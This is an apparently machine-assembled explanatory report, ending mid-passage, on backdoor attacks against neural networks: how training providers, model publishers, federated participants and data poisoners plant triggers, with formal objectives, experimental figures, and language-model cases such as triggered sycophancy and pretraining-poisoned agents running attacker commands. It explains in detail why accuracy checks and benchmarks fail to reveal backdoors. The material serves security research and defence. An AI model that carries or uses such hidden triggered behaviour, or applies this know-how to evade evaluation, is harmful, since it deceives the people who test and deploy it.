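# Backdoor attacks through outsourced training, downloaded models and federated learning

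## What is a backdoored neural network, and who can plant one?

A backdoored neural network behaves normally on ordinary inputs but misbehaves when an input carries a trigger, a property that an attacker chose in advance. The attacker plants this behaviour before the model goes into use, usually by interfering with its training, and activates it later by presenting the trigger. Researchers also call such a model a trojaned network or, following *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), a BadNet. The word "backdoor" comes from ordinary software. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) compares the attack to malicious operating-system code that admits anyone who types the attacker's secret password but otherwise leaves the system working as usual.

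Backdoors are a practical concern because many users do not train their models alone. Some pay a cloud provider to train a model, some download a finished model and adapt it, and some take part in federated learning, in which many participants train one shared model without pooling their data. Each arrangement lets someone else influence the model's weights.

Gu and colleagues' main example is a classifier for US street signs, which a self-driving car might use. The classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers, passes it through layers of arithmetic, and outputs a probability for each type of sign. The weights are the numbers, often millions of them, that determine this arithmetic. During training, an algorithm goes through labelled photographs and adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how far the network's predictions are from the labels. The user keeps some labelled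 photographs out of training as a validation set, and the share of these that the network classifies correctly is its validation accuracy.

Suppose whoever trained a traffic-sign network made it label a stop sign with a yellow sticky note as "speed limit". The network still classifies clean signs correctly, and the validation set contains no signs with sticky notes, so the measured accuracy looks fine. A car using this network would stop at ordinary stop signs but might drive through the one the attacker had marked. The sticky note is the trigger, and the hidden link between the note and the wrong label is the backdoor.

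An attacker could build a backdoored network by attaching a second network that detects the sticky note and overrides the first. But the user would notice the extra part, because the user normally specifies the architecture (the number of layers, their sizes and the functions that connect them). Gu and colleagues therefore consider a harder task, in which the attacker must fit the trigger detector into the user's architecture by finding suitable weights. Some later attacks tamper with the architecture, but they are less common, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors.

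The same definition applies to language models. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) considers an adversary who distributes a model that responds normally to clean text and harmfully to text with a hidden trigger. The training objective has one term that preserves clean behaviour, another that enforces the triggered behaviour, and a factor that sets the strength of the backdoor. The harm can go well beyond a wrong label. Reese and colleagues list backdoors that bypass a model's safety training or make it write vulnerable code.

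### The two-part goal

Gu and colleagues formalize the attacker's aim in outsourced training. For an input $x$, a network with architecture $F$ and weights $\Theta$ outputs a list of class probabilities, $F_\Theta(x)$. The predicted class, $\arg\max F_\Theta(x)$, is the one with the highest probability. Honest training would have produced weights $\Theta^*$, but the attacker returns $\Theta^{adv}$.

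The user accepts the returned weights only if accuracy on the validation set $D_{valid}$ reaches an acceptance threshold $a^*$. The attacker's first goal is to meet it:

$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta^{adv}}, D_{valid}) \geq a^*$$

$\mathcal{A}$ stands for accuracy. The threshold can come from the user's knowledge of the task, the accuracy of a simpler model the user trained in-house, or a service agreement with the trainer.

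The second goal concerns triggered inputs. Let $\mathcal{P}(x)$ equal 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 if it does not, and let $l(x) = \arg\max F_{\Theta^{adv}}(x)$ be the class that the backdoored network outputs for a triggered input. Then for every $x$ with $\mathcal{P}(x) = 1$,

$$l(x) \neq \arg\max F_{\Theta^*}(x)$$

In words, on every input with the trigger, the output must differ from that of an honestly trained model.

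The first condition compares the backdoored model's accuracy with a fixed number rather than with the honest model's accuracy. If honest training would reach 95% and the user asks for only 90%, the attacker's model can be five points less accurate and still pass. Later definitions tend to be stricter. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2022) requires the backdoored model to perform about as well on clean data as a benign one. The second condition does refer to the honest model, but it doesn't mention the true label. This hardly matters when the honest model is accurate, since its output is then nearly always the true label.

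The phrase "for every $x$" is also an ideal that real attacks only approach, so researchers report an attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Chen and colleagues ask for a high probability of success, such as 90%. Guo and colleagues sensibly leave out test images that already belong to the attacker's chosen class. If that class is speed-limit signs, then correctly classifying a speed-limit sign with a sticky note on it is no evidence of a backdoor. The companion measure is clean accuracy, the share of trigger-free inputs that the model handles correctly.

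The function $l$ determines whether an attack is targeted or untargeted. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong answer, such as "speed limit" for a marked stop sign, or a swap of two labels. An untargeted attack succeeds whenever the network gets a triggered input wrong. Attacks also differ in which inputs the trigger affects. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes class-agnostic backdoors, where the trigger works on inputs of any class, from class-specific ones, where it works only on inputs of certain classes. For example, a sticky note might change the output for stop signs but not for other signs.

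The definition allows the trigger to be any property that a network can recognise, such as a sticker, a patch of pixels, a pair of glasses, a phrase, or the colour of a car.

### Backdoors and adversarial examples

Stickers can also fool a network that nobody has tampered with. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) designed black and white stickers that make an honestly trained classifier label a stop sign as a Speed Limit 45 sign. An image of the altered sign is an adversarial example, which is a modified input $x'$, close to an original $x$, that the network misclassifies. As with backdoors, an attack is targeted if the attacker chooses which wrong label $y^*$ the network should give, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

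To find the stickers, Eykholt and colleagues start from an optimisation problem. With the network $f_\theta$ fixed, they look for the change $\delta$ to the image that minimises

$$\lambda \lVert \delta \rVert_p + J(f_\theta(x+\delta), y^*)$$

The first term penalises large changes, with $\lambda$ setting the weight of the penalty, and $J$ measures how far the network's output is from the target label. The attack averages $J$ over many photographed and simulated views of the sign, so that it still works when the distance, angle or light changes. A mask confines the change to patches on the sign that resemble graffiti. This calculation determines what the stickers look like, so their appearance depends on the network under attack.

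A backdoor attacker works in the opposite order, choosing the trigger first and then looking for weights that respond to it. The trigger can therefore be convenient or inconspicuous, which is the advantage that Gu and colleagues claim over adversarial stickers. According to Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, adversarial examples exploit the boundaries that a model already draws between classes, while a backdoor attack moves those boundaries. Gu and colleagues also expect backdoors to remain a threat even if adversarial examples are eliminated. Neural networks are meant to recognise particular features and treat inputs accordingly, so a backdoor need not look like a malfunction.

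Whether a backdoor is worth the extra trouble compared with an adversarial example depends on the trigger. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call pixel-pattern backdoors "strictly weaker" than adversarial examples, since the attacker has to corrupt the training as well as alter the input, when altering the input would have been enough. That seems a little harsh, because an adversarial attacker needs access to the model, many queries to it, or a similar model to practise on, whereas using a sticky note as a trigger needs no calculation. Their argument is stronger for semantic backdoors, whose triggers are features of the scene or text itself, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the input. Suppose an attacker wants cars to mistake a certain advertisement for a stop sign. Adversarial examples would require altering hundreds of physical billboards, while a semantic backdoor would make every car that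 runs the model misread the unaltered advertisement.

A semantic backdoor, such as one that responds to a car's colour, does not require control of the test data, because the attacker does not have to add a pattern to the input. Semantic backdoors are therefore also an exception to a common description of backdoor attacks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, writes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

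Backdoors and adversarial examples can be hard to tell apart from a model's behaviour alone. Reese and colleagues note that if a patch on an image causes a sharp misclassification, the cause may be either one, and that a network that keeps getting one class wrong may just be badly trained. Gao and colleagues call an adversarial patch that works on many different images a "ghost" backdoor, because a clean model can have one too. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, proved that a backdoored model also responds to alternative triggers, patterns that the attacker never used in training. A backdoor is therefore defined mostly by its origin, as behaviour that somebody trained or edited into the weights.

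### Three positions from which to plant one

Gao and colleagues trace an early neural-network backdoor to 2013, but research on the subject began to grow rapidly in 2017. *BadNets* defined two of the three scenarios this report covers.

In outsourced training, the user sends an architecture and a training set to a trainer, who returns the weights. The trainer may add examples, change labels, alter settings such as the learning rate, or set weights by hand. The user sees only the returned weights. This threat model is still in use. The programme that Reese and colleagues describe, which began in 2020, assumed that a third party develops the model and that the buyer must validate it on arrival.

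The other *BadNets* scenario is transfer learning. The attacker publishes a pretrained model in an online repository, and a user downloads it and adapts it to a related task, often by replacing and retraining only the last few layers. For example, a user might adapt a network for US signs to Swedish ones. The attacker wants the adapted model to be accurate on the new task but to answer triggered inputs differently from an honestly trained model adapted to the same task. The second goal is untargeted. Gao and colleagues point out about one such attack that a publisher who does not know the new task's labels cannot steer the adapted model towards one of them.

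Bagdasaryan and colleagues developed a backdoor attack on federated learning in 2018. In each round of federated learning, a server sends the current global model to a random selection of participants, such as smartphones. Each participant trains a copy on its private data and returns an update, the difference between its new weights and the global ones. The server averages the updates into the next global model. An attacker who controls one phone controls the update it submits and everything else that happens on it, but cannot control how the server combines updates or what honest participants do. The attacker can compensate for the averaging by scaling up the malicious update, a method called model replacement. The attacker also wants the backdoor to persist for many rounds after the attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues still count an attack as successful if the backdoor works well for a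 single round, reasoning that a security hole is dangerous even if someone patches it later.

| | Outsourced training | Downloaded model, then transfer learning | Federated learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the data | The user supplies the training set; the attacker can add to it and relabel it | Full control of the data for the original model; none over the user's new data | Only the data of the participants that the attacker controls |
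| Control of the training procedure | Full | Full for the original model; none over the adaptation | Full on the attacker's own participants; none elsewhere |
| Control of the final weights | Full, within the user's architecture | Full over the published weights; the user then changes some or all of them | Full over the submitted update; the server averages it with others |
| Control of later training | None; the scenario assumes that the user deploys the weights as returned | None | Only in rounds when the server selects the attacker's participants |
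| What the attacker does not know | The user's validation set | The user's new data and, typically, the new classes | Other participants' data, when selection will come, and possibly the number of participants and the server's learning rate |
| Check to pass | Accuracy of at least a* on the user's validation set | Accuracy on the original task, using public or private validation data; then accuracy on the new task | High accuracy of the global model on its main task; possibly a filter for unusual updates, if the server can inspect them |

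The last row is looser for federated learning because Bagdasaryan and colleagues set no threshold like $a^*$. Their attacker aims to keep accuracy on the main task high, which they measure on held-out data. Many federated systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, so the server cannot check them individually.

### The attacker who can only contribute data

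A fourth kind of attacker tampers with the training data but doesn't train the model. Chen and colleagues describe an attacker who knows neither the victim's model nor its training set and can only add a small number of examples to the data, perhaps as an insider on the team that collects it. Each example pairs an input containing the trigger with the label the attacker wants. The victim then trains the model as usual on the contaminated data.

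An attacker who controls only the data has much less freedom than an outsourced trainer, who may return any weights that reach $a^*$. The data-only attacker must accept the weights that the victim's own training procedure produces, using the ordinary loss summed over clean and poisoned examples. The attacker cannot choose the learning rate, rewrite the loss or edit the weights. Sometimes the attacker cannot change the labels either, and attacks that work under this restriction are called clean-label attacks.

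An attacker who can only poison the data also faces a defender who can check it. Guo and colleagues, who divide the field into full control and partial control of training, observe that a victim who trains the model can inspect the training data and filter out suspicious examples. The poisoned images therefore have to look innocent to anyone who inspects them. A customer who outsources training or downloads a model cannot make this check, because the attacker handled the data, and federated learning is designed so that the server cannot see its participants' data. But the data-only attacker does not need the victim to choose a malicious supplier. A poisoned image on a public website may be enough, if someone collects it.

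It helps to distinguish this attacker from data poisoning, which is a technique. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) describes poisoned training data as the common way to introduce a backdoor, and Gu and colleagues mostly used it, although their attacker had access to the whole training procedure. Researchers do not always make this distinction clear. Gao and colleagues discuss Chen and colleagues' attack under outsourced training, with an attacker who has access to the data and the model, although Chen and colleagues ruled out that access. NIST uses the term "model poisoning" only for attacks in which the adversary controls the model's parameters, as a malicious supplier or federated participant does.

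An older use of data poisoning is to make a model perform worse overall. NIST notes that standard performance measures usually expose such attacks because accuracy drops. A backdoor attacker, with or without control of the training, tries to keep those measures unchanged.

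## Why does a backdoored model pass an accuracy check?

An accuracy check rarely includes the inputs that a backdoor affects. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small language model trained to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even if the user suggests a wrong answer. Poisoned training examples make it agree with the user whenever the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". The model still answers about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, the same as without the poisoned examples, and a tester could find the phrase only by guessing it.

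### What the check measures

In outsourced training, the user measures accuracy on a private validation set. Keeping the set private stops the trainer from training on it, but does little against a backdoor. The private examples usually resemble the training set that the user sent, so the trainer can hold back part of that training set, measure clean accuracy on it, and estimate the accuracy the user will measure.

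A user who downloads a model can check its accuracy before adapting it and again on the new task afterwards. The first check often uses the public validation set that, according to Gu and colleagues, typically comes with the model. The publisher has less control over the second result because the user's training has changed the weights. But the user also has less idea what accuracy to expect, since there may be no published figure for this combination of model and data.

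In federated learning, the accuracy check applies to the global model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested a next-word predictor on 5,034 held-out Reddit posts from the month before the training data. A server can repeat such a test after every round and compare the new global model with earlier ones. A customer who receives only the finished model has no earlier versions to compare it with.

### Where the threshold comes from

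A user who outsources training has to set the acceptance threshold $a^*$ without knowing how accurate an honestly trained model would be. Prior knowledge of the task, such as published results on similar data, gives only a rough estimate. Training a simpler model in-house gives a more definite number, but it is usually low, because the user is paying for a larger model in the hope of beating it. The threshold may also come from a service agreement, but a provider has good reason to promise less than it expects to deliver.

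To notice a small drop in accuracy, the user would need to compare the model with one trained without a backdoor, using the same architecture and training data, but training such a model is the job the user outsourced.

Comparing a suspect model's accuracy with that of a single honestly trained model is imprecise, because training involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples, that make each run produce a different network. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) cites work by Picard in which random seeds alone changed test accuracy by up to 1.3 points on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. On the larger ImageNet benchmark, Picard found a gap of 0.5 points between the best and worst of 50 seeds, according to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026). A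 backdoored network that scores half a point below an honestly trained one could therefore be mistaken for an honestly trained network with an unfavorable seed.

Much of this variation seems to come from the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* found that accuracy varies much less between honest networks on the whole population of inputs than on any particular sample. A larger validation set would therefore make a small drop in accuracy easier to see, provided the user had honest networks to compare with.

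### How often a validation set contains the trigger

Suppose that a share $q$ of natural inputs carries the trigger and that the user draws $n$ validation examples independently. Each example lacks the trigger with probability $1-q$, so the probability that at least one contains it is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If the trigger is an artificial sticker that never appears on real signs, $q$ is zero, so this probability is also zero, however large the validation set. In their experiments on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues made sure the trigger never appeared in ordinary images by using a bright pixel in a corner that is always dark in those images.

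A semantic trigger, such as a car's colour, occurs naturally. The table shows what happens with 5,000 validation examples, assuming the backdoor always works and an honest network would have classified the triggered examples correctly.

| Share of natural inputs with the trigger | Chance that the set contains at least one | Expected number in the set | Expected loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
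| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 39% | 0.5 | 0.01 points |
| 1 in 2,000 | 92% | 2.5 | 0.05 points |
| 1 in 100 | Almost 100% | 50 | 1 point |

An accuracy check can miss a backdoor even when the test set includes a triggered example, because a single error in 5,000 lowers accuracy by only 0.02 points, far less than the variation from chance. If a network's true accuracy is $a$, its measured accuracy on $n$ examples has a standard error of $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. At 99.5% accuracy and 1,000 examples, the standard error is about 0.22 points, so a network without a backdoor could easily score anywhere from 99.1% to 99.9%. The largest loss of clean accuracy among Gu and colleagues' single-target digit attacks was 0.17 points, which is less than one standard error on a 1,000-example test set.

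Testing two networks on the same examples reduces noise, because only the examples that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. *PolyRoute* (2026), a multilingual benchmark paper, puts the smallest detectable difference in accuracy at about $3.42\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the share of such examples and $n$ is the total number of examples. This assumes a 1% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If $d$ is 1% and $n$ is 10,000, the smallest detectable difference is 0.34 percentage points. However, this method requires an honestly trained network for comparison.

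A user who inspects the individual errors might have a better chance of noticing the backdoor. At 99.5% accuracy there would be only about 25 errors in 5,000 examples, and a green car labelled "bird" might look odd. But networks without backdoors also make odd mistakes, so one mislabelled green car gives little reason to suspect that the colour caused the error.

### Why clean accuracy barely falls

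Planting a backdoor could damage a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, so attackers usually train on a mixture of clean and triggered examples. The loss then penalises mistakes on both. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, for example, put 20 backdoor images in every batch of 64. Mixing the examples works if the network has enough spare capacity to learn an extra rule and the trigger is distinctive enough that the rule does not affect clean inputs.

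Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, analyse spare capacity mathematically. Their simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the total is positive. Suppose that natural inputs never vary in some direction $\eta$, just as ordinary digit images never use the corner pixel. The trigger adds $\eta$ to an input. Let $w^*$ be the honest weights, with no component along $\eta$, and let the backdoored weights be $w^* + c\eta$ for some positive number $c$. The totals for a clean input $x$ and its triggered version are then

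$$\langle w^*+c\eta,\; x\rangle = \langle w^*, x\rangle$$

$$\langle w^*+c\eta,\; x+\eta\rangle = \langle w^*, x\rangle + c\lVert\eta\rVert^2$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The clean total doesn't change, because $x$ has no component along $\eta$, so in this idealised case the backdoor doesn't reduce accuracy on clean inputs. The triggered total rises by $c\lVert\eta\rVert^2$, so a large enough $c$ makes the model answer "yes" to every triggered input.

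Manoj and Blum prove that, given enough clean and triggered examples, ordinary training on poisoned data will with high probability produce a classifier that is accurate on clean inputs and wrong on triggered ones. The triggered examples can still be a tiny share of the dataset. To extend the idea beyond linear classifiers, Manoj and Blum define memorization capacity, the largest number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a classifier could label in any way while remaining correct on natural inputs. Some learning problems have too little of this capacity for a backdoor to exist. Large neural networks probably have plenty, since they can fit much more than most tasks require.

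Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, trained an image classifier on two CIFAR-10 classes, with 5% of the training images poisoned by a small corner patch. Accuracy on clean images rose as they made the patch stronger. A strong patch makes the poisoned images easy to fit separately. Without a patch, they would simply be mislabelled, and fitting them would distort how the network treats ordinary images.

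However, a stronger training trigger is not always better for the attacker. In practice the size of a real sticker limits the trigger's strength at test time, and Flynn and colleagues kept that strength fixed. Attack success then rose to a peak and declined. For one type of loss, they show that the classifier's weight along the trigger direction is approximately

$$\frac{A\alpha}{B+C\alpha^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the training trigger and $A$, $B$ and $C$ are positive constants. The weight is largest at $\alpha=\sqrt{B/C}$. Beyond that point the training trigger is so strong that a small weight is enough to fit it, and the weaker trigger at test time has less effect.

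Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) found in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* that a trigger of a given size works best in the direction where clean examples thin out fastest. If the clean data doesn't vary at all in some direction, as in the linear example, even a very small trigger can succeed.

### When the check does catch an attack

Accuracy testing can expose a backdoor whose trigger is common in real data. If a model with 99.5% accuracy is tested on 1,000 examples, the trigger would have to appear in roughly one natural input in 200 before the extra errors clearly exceeded the sampling noise. Attackers can choose much rarer triggers. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used green cars, which appear in only 30 CIFAR-10 images, or about one in 2,000.

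*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) describes edge-case backdoors, which make a network misclassify natural inputs whose probability is above zero but no greater than some small $p$. In one example, the backdoored network labels pictures of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. A network without the backdoor would normally classify such inputs correctly, but an accuracy check is unlikely to reveal the difference because the test set is unlikely to include them. The attack excludes inputs with zero probability because a detector for unfamiliar data can spot those more easily. A rarer trigger affects fewer people unless the attacker arranges for it to appear.

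An accuracy check can also catch a backdoor that changes predictions on clean inputs. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a pixel-pattern backdoor with too little clean data, the model overfitted and labelled most inputs "bird". Only a tenth of CIFAR-10 images are birds, so that model would fail even a lenient accuracy threshold. They needed 20,000 clean images to avoid the problem.

Stronger backdoors tend to reduce accuracy on clean inputs more, and whether the user notices depends on the accuracy they require. Gu and colleagues found that errors on clean digit images increased with the share of triggered images in the training set. They also amplified the neurons that respond to the trigger in a US sign network before adapting it to Swedish signs. On clean Swedish signs, a network without a backdoor reached 72.7% accuracy and the backdoored network reached 74.9% without amplification,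 but amplification by factors of 10, 20 and 100 lowered this to 71.3%, 68.3% and 59.4%. A user who required 72% would have rejected all three amplified networks, but lowering the requirement to 65% would have let two of them pass.

An average can also hide a large loss in one class. One of Gu and colleagues' backdoored traffic-sign networks, triggered by a picture of a bomb, had an average clean accuracy of 87.1%, compared with 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. On speed-limit signs, its accuracy was 76.3%, compared with 88.3%. Separate thresholds for each class would make such a loss easier to detect, although accuracy measured on fewer examples is noisier. With 100 speed-limit signs and an accuracy of 88%, the standard error is about 3.2 points, so a 12-point drop would stand out but a two-point one would not.

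*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) uses per-class errors to defend federated learning against backdoors. In each round, randomly chosen participants run the new global model on their own data, compare its errors in each class with those of recent global models, and vote on whether to accept it. In tests on images of objects and handwritten characters, the method detected up to 100% of backdoor injections and raised false alarms less than 5% of the time. The validating participants had no triggered examples, so they were detecting the backdoor's side effects on clean data. An attacker who doesn't know the participants' data cannot easily suppress those side effects.

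### Benchmark scores for language models

A benchmark score is also an average over inputs that probably lack the trigger. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned, and then taught them to carry out tasks on a command line. After the training on web text, their largest poisoned models, with 4 billion parameters, averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, and an unpoisoned model averaged 58.3%. On a clean command-line test, the finished models produced the attacker's command 0.0% of the time. When the request contained the trigger, a file path that included a particular company's name, the most successful attack produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. Hu and colleagues conclude that testing capability on clean inputs "gives no hint" of the backdoor.

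That trigger is absent from ordinary benchmarks but could be common on the target company's machines, so $q$ can be zero in the test data but high in use. If the company tested the model on its own files, it might include the trigger by accident, which is a good reason to test on data from where the model will run.

An unchanged score is weaker evidence when the test is too hard or has too few questions. *Winter Soldier* (2025) compares clean and poisoned language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the largest clean model scored 24.5% and its poisoned counterparts scored between 24.4% and 25.6%. Guessing would also score about 25%, because each question has four options, so the test could not detect a loss of ability. The scores on an easier science test are more informative, at 64.4% for the clean model and 63.5% to 64.4% for the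 poisoned ones. In *BadEngram* (2026), a clean model answered 87 of 100 questions correctly and a backdoored one answered 84. The difference is within sampling noise, as the paper notes, but a test this small could also miss a real loss of several points.

Testing directly for the harmful behaviour takes many prompts if the behaviour is rare. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested poisoned models on 100 clean prompts per setting, and in most settings the attacker's target output never appeared. Zero cases in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that detecting a fall in a model's rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,679 prompts per model. None of the eight test suites it examined contains that many. Adding prompts will not reveal the triggered behaviour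 if none of them can contain the trigger.

Even poisoning without a trigger can leave benchmark scores unchanged. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber and colleagues, 2025) studied models trained on data that contained 0.001% misinformation. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that these models' harmful completions increased by 4.8% while their scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same.

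Tests that resemble the model's actual work may detect damage that general tests miss. In *Stateful Agent Backdoors*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in four language models that operate software tools. Accuracy on the general test MMLU changed by less than one point for all four. On WebShop, a simulated shopping task, one model's average score fell from 55.33 to 42.39, while the other three improved. The additional training may have caused the drop, rather than the backdoor itself, but a buyer would still have a reason to reject the model. The backdoors also sometimes activated without their trigger. Between 0% and 7.3% of each model's trigger-free runs included some action from the attack, though at most 0.7% included an attempt at its final step. A test that scored only the completed task could miss these actions, but a record of every tool the model used might reveal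 them.

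## What can a malicious training provider do?

A malicious training provider can plant a backdoor by adding training examples and otherwise doing the job the customer paid for. After receiving the customer's architecture and training set, the provider copies some examples, adds the trigger to the copies, gives them the label it wants, and trains the network on the originals and copies together. The customer then checks the returned weights against the threshold $a^*$.

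Honest training looks for the weights $\Theta$ that minimise the loss $\mathcal{L}$ over the customer's examples, each an input $x$ with a correct label $z$. The malicious provider minimises a longer sum:

$$\sum_{(x,z)\in D_{train}} \mathcal{L}(F_\Theta(x),\, z)\;+\sum_{(x,z)\in S} \mathcal{L}(F_\Theta(\tau(x)),\, t(z))$$

Here $S$ is a random sample of the training set, $\tau(x)$ is the input with the trigger added, and $t(z)$ is the attacker's label. The first sum keeps clean accuracy high and the second installs the backdoor. Both are computed with the same weights, so one network has to learn both tasks.

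### Fitting a trigger detector into a fixed architecture

Gu and colleagues first used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to test whether an ordinary network has the capacity to learn both tasks. Their network had two convolutional layers, which slide small pattern detectors called filters across the image, followed by two fully connected layers. In the most demanding attack, called all-to-all, the trigger raises every answer by one, so a triggered 3 becomes a 4.

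If the attacker could choose the architecture, they could build this backdoor from three networks: a normal classifier, a copy with shifted labels, and a trigger detector that chooses between them. But the customer's architecture has no room for the extra weights, so the attacker has to train one network to reproduce the combined behavior of all three.

The backdoored network, or BadNet, had enough capacity to learn both the correct labels for clean digits and the attacker's labels for digits with the trigger. The all-to-all BadNet misclassified 0.48% of clean digits, compared with 0.50% for the honestly trained network. It failed to give the attacker's label for only 0.56% of triggered digits.

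Gu and colleagues also tested all 90 attacks that make a model read one digit as another, using a single bright pixel as the trigger. Accuracy on clean images barely changed in any of them, and the least successful attack, which made the model read 1s as 5s, failed on only 0.09% of triggered images.

The attack still worked when triggered images made up only 10% of the training set. That is a large share compared with data-only attacks, but a provider has little need to keep it small, because nobody else sees the data during training.

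Some of the BadNets' first-layer filters appeared to specialise in detecting the trigger. The trigger is easy to detect in the digit images because it is always the same size and in the same corner.

### The traffic-sign experiments

To detect and classify street signs, Gu and colleagues used Faster R-CNN, a network that finds regions of a photograph that might contain an object and then classifies each region. They trained it on a dataset of 8,612 images of US signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. Stickers on street signs appear in photographs at many sizes and angles. Gu and colleagues pasted the triggers onto the images digitally, scaling them to fit each sign but not adjusting them for its angle.

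They then trained one BadNet per trigger to label triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. All figures are percentages.

| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, stop signs | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Clean accuracy, warning signs | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average clean accuracy | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
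| Triggered stop signs labelled "speed limit" | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

All three BadNets mislabelled more than 90% of stop signs bearing their triggers, as the attacker intended. A customer who asked for an average accuracy of 87% would have accepted all of them, and the one with the flower trigger scored higher than the honestly trained network.

Like the bomb BadNet, the yellow-square and flower BadNets lost accuracy on speed-limit signs, by 5.4 and 3.6 points, while all three gained accuracy on warning signs. The average accuracies are consistent with a test set in which nearly half the signs are warnings and fewer than a quarter are speed limits, so the gains on warning signs offset much of the loss in the averages. If every class counted equally, the flower BadNet would score 89.2% and the honest network 89.7%.

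A customer who required 85% accuracy in every class would have accepted the honestly trained network and rejected all three BadNets. But the provider could measure each class's accuracy before delivery and retrain until the weak class recovered. Gu and colleagues did not try to hide the drop in accuracy, so their experiment doesn't show how hard that would be.

A second kind of attack gave each triggered sign a random wrong label. With the yellow square as its trigger, this BadNet classified 86.4% of clean signs correctly but only 1.3% of triggered ones. The honestly trained network scored 82.0% on signs with the square, eight points below its accuracy on clean signs. The square therefore causes some errors by itself, but the backdoor causes most of the BadNet's errors on triggered signs.

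Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The BadNet labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, although the squares in its training images were all digital. The backdoor can therefore work on a physical object, but one sign is too little evidence to estimate how often it would work from a moving car, in rain or at dusk.

### Neurons that respond only to the trigger

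In the traffic-sign BadNets, Gu and colleagues found the trigger detector in the last convolutional layer, where a network has already combined edges and patches of colour into larger shapes. They saw no obvious trigger filters in the first layer. To find the detector, they averaged each neuron's activation, or output, over clean images and over triggered ones. Three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present, and the trigger did not affect the others.

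The network therefore seems to build its trigger detector over several layers, much as it learns to recognise a sign. Gu and colleagues amplified neurons in this detector before moving to Swedish signs.

### Changing the training settings and the order of the data

A malicious training provider can adjust the training run until the model learns the backdoor, which an attacker who can only contribute data cannot do. In some of the digit attacks, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size (how far the weights move at each update) and the batch size (the number of examples used for each update) before the training error settled at a low value.

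A provider can even plant a backdoor using nothing but the customer's own correctly labelled examples. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, did this by choosing which examples the network saw at each step. Each update follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights alters the loss fastest, averaged over a batch. Their attacker works out the gradient that a batch of poisoned examples $\hat{X}$ would produce, then searches the genuine data $X$ for a batch $X_i$ with nearly the same gradient:

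$$\min_{X_i \subset X}\; \lVert \nabla_\theta L(\hat{X}, \theta) - \nabla_\theta L(X_i, \theta) \rVert$$

Training on $X_i$ changes the weights roughly as training on the poisoned batch would have. Finding an exact match takes too much computation, but trying random batches and keeping a close match worked well enough. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 91% of the time when the attacker could compute the model's loss directly, and 68% when the attacker had to use a substitute model. These rates varied by 13 and 19 percentage points respectively. Ordinary poisoning worked 99% of the time.

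Shumailov and colleagues assumed an attacker hidden in the storage or data-loading software. A provider has access to the model, so the 91% figure applies. Since poisoning is simpler and more reliable, a provider would probably choose their method only if someone was going to inspect the training data.

### Editing the weights directly

A provider can also train an honest network and add the backdoor afterwards. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to do this without any further training. The procedure takes advantage of neurons that the network hardly uses:

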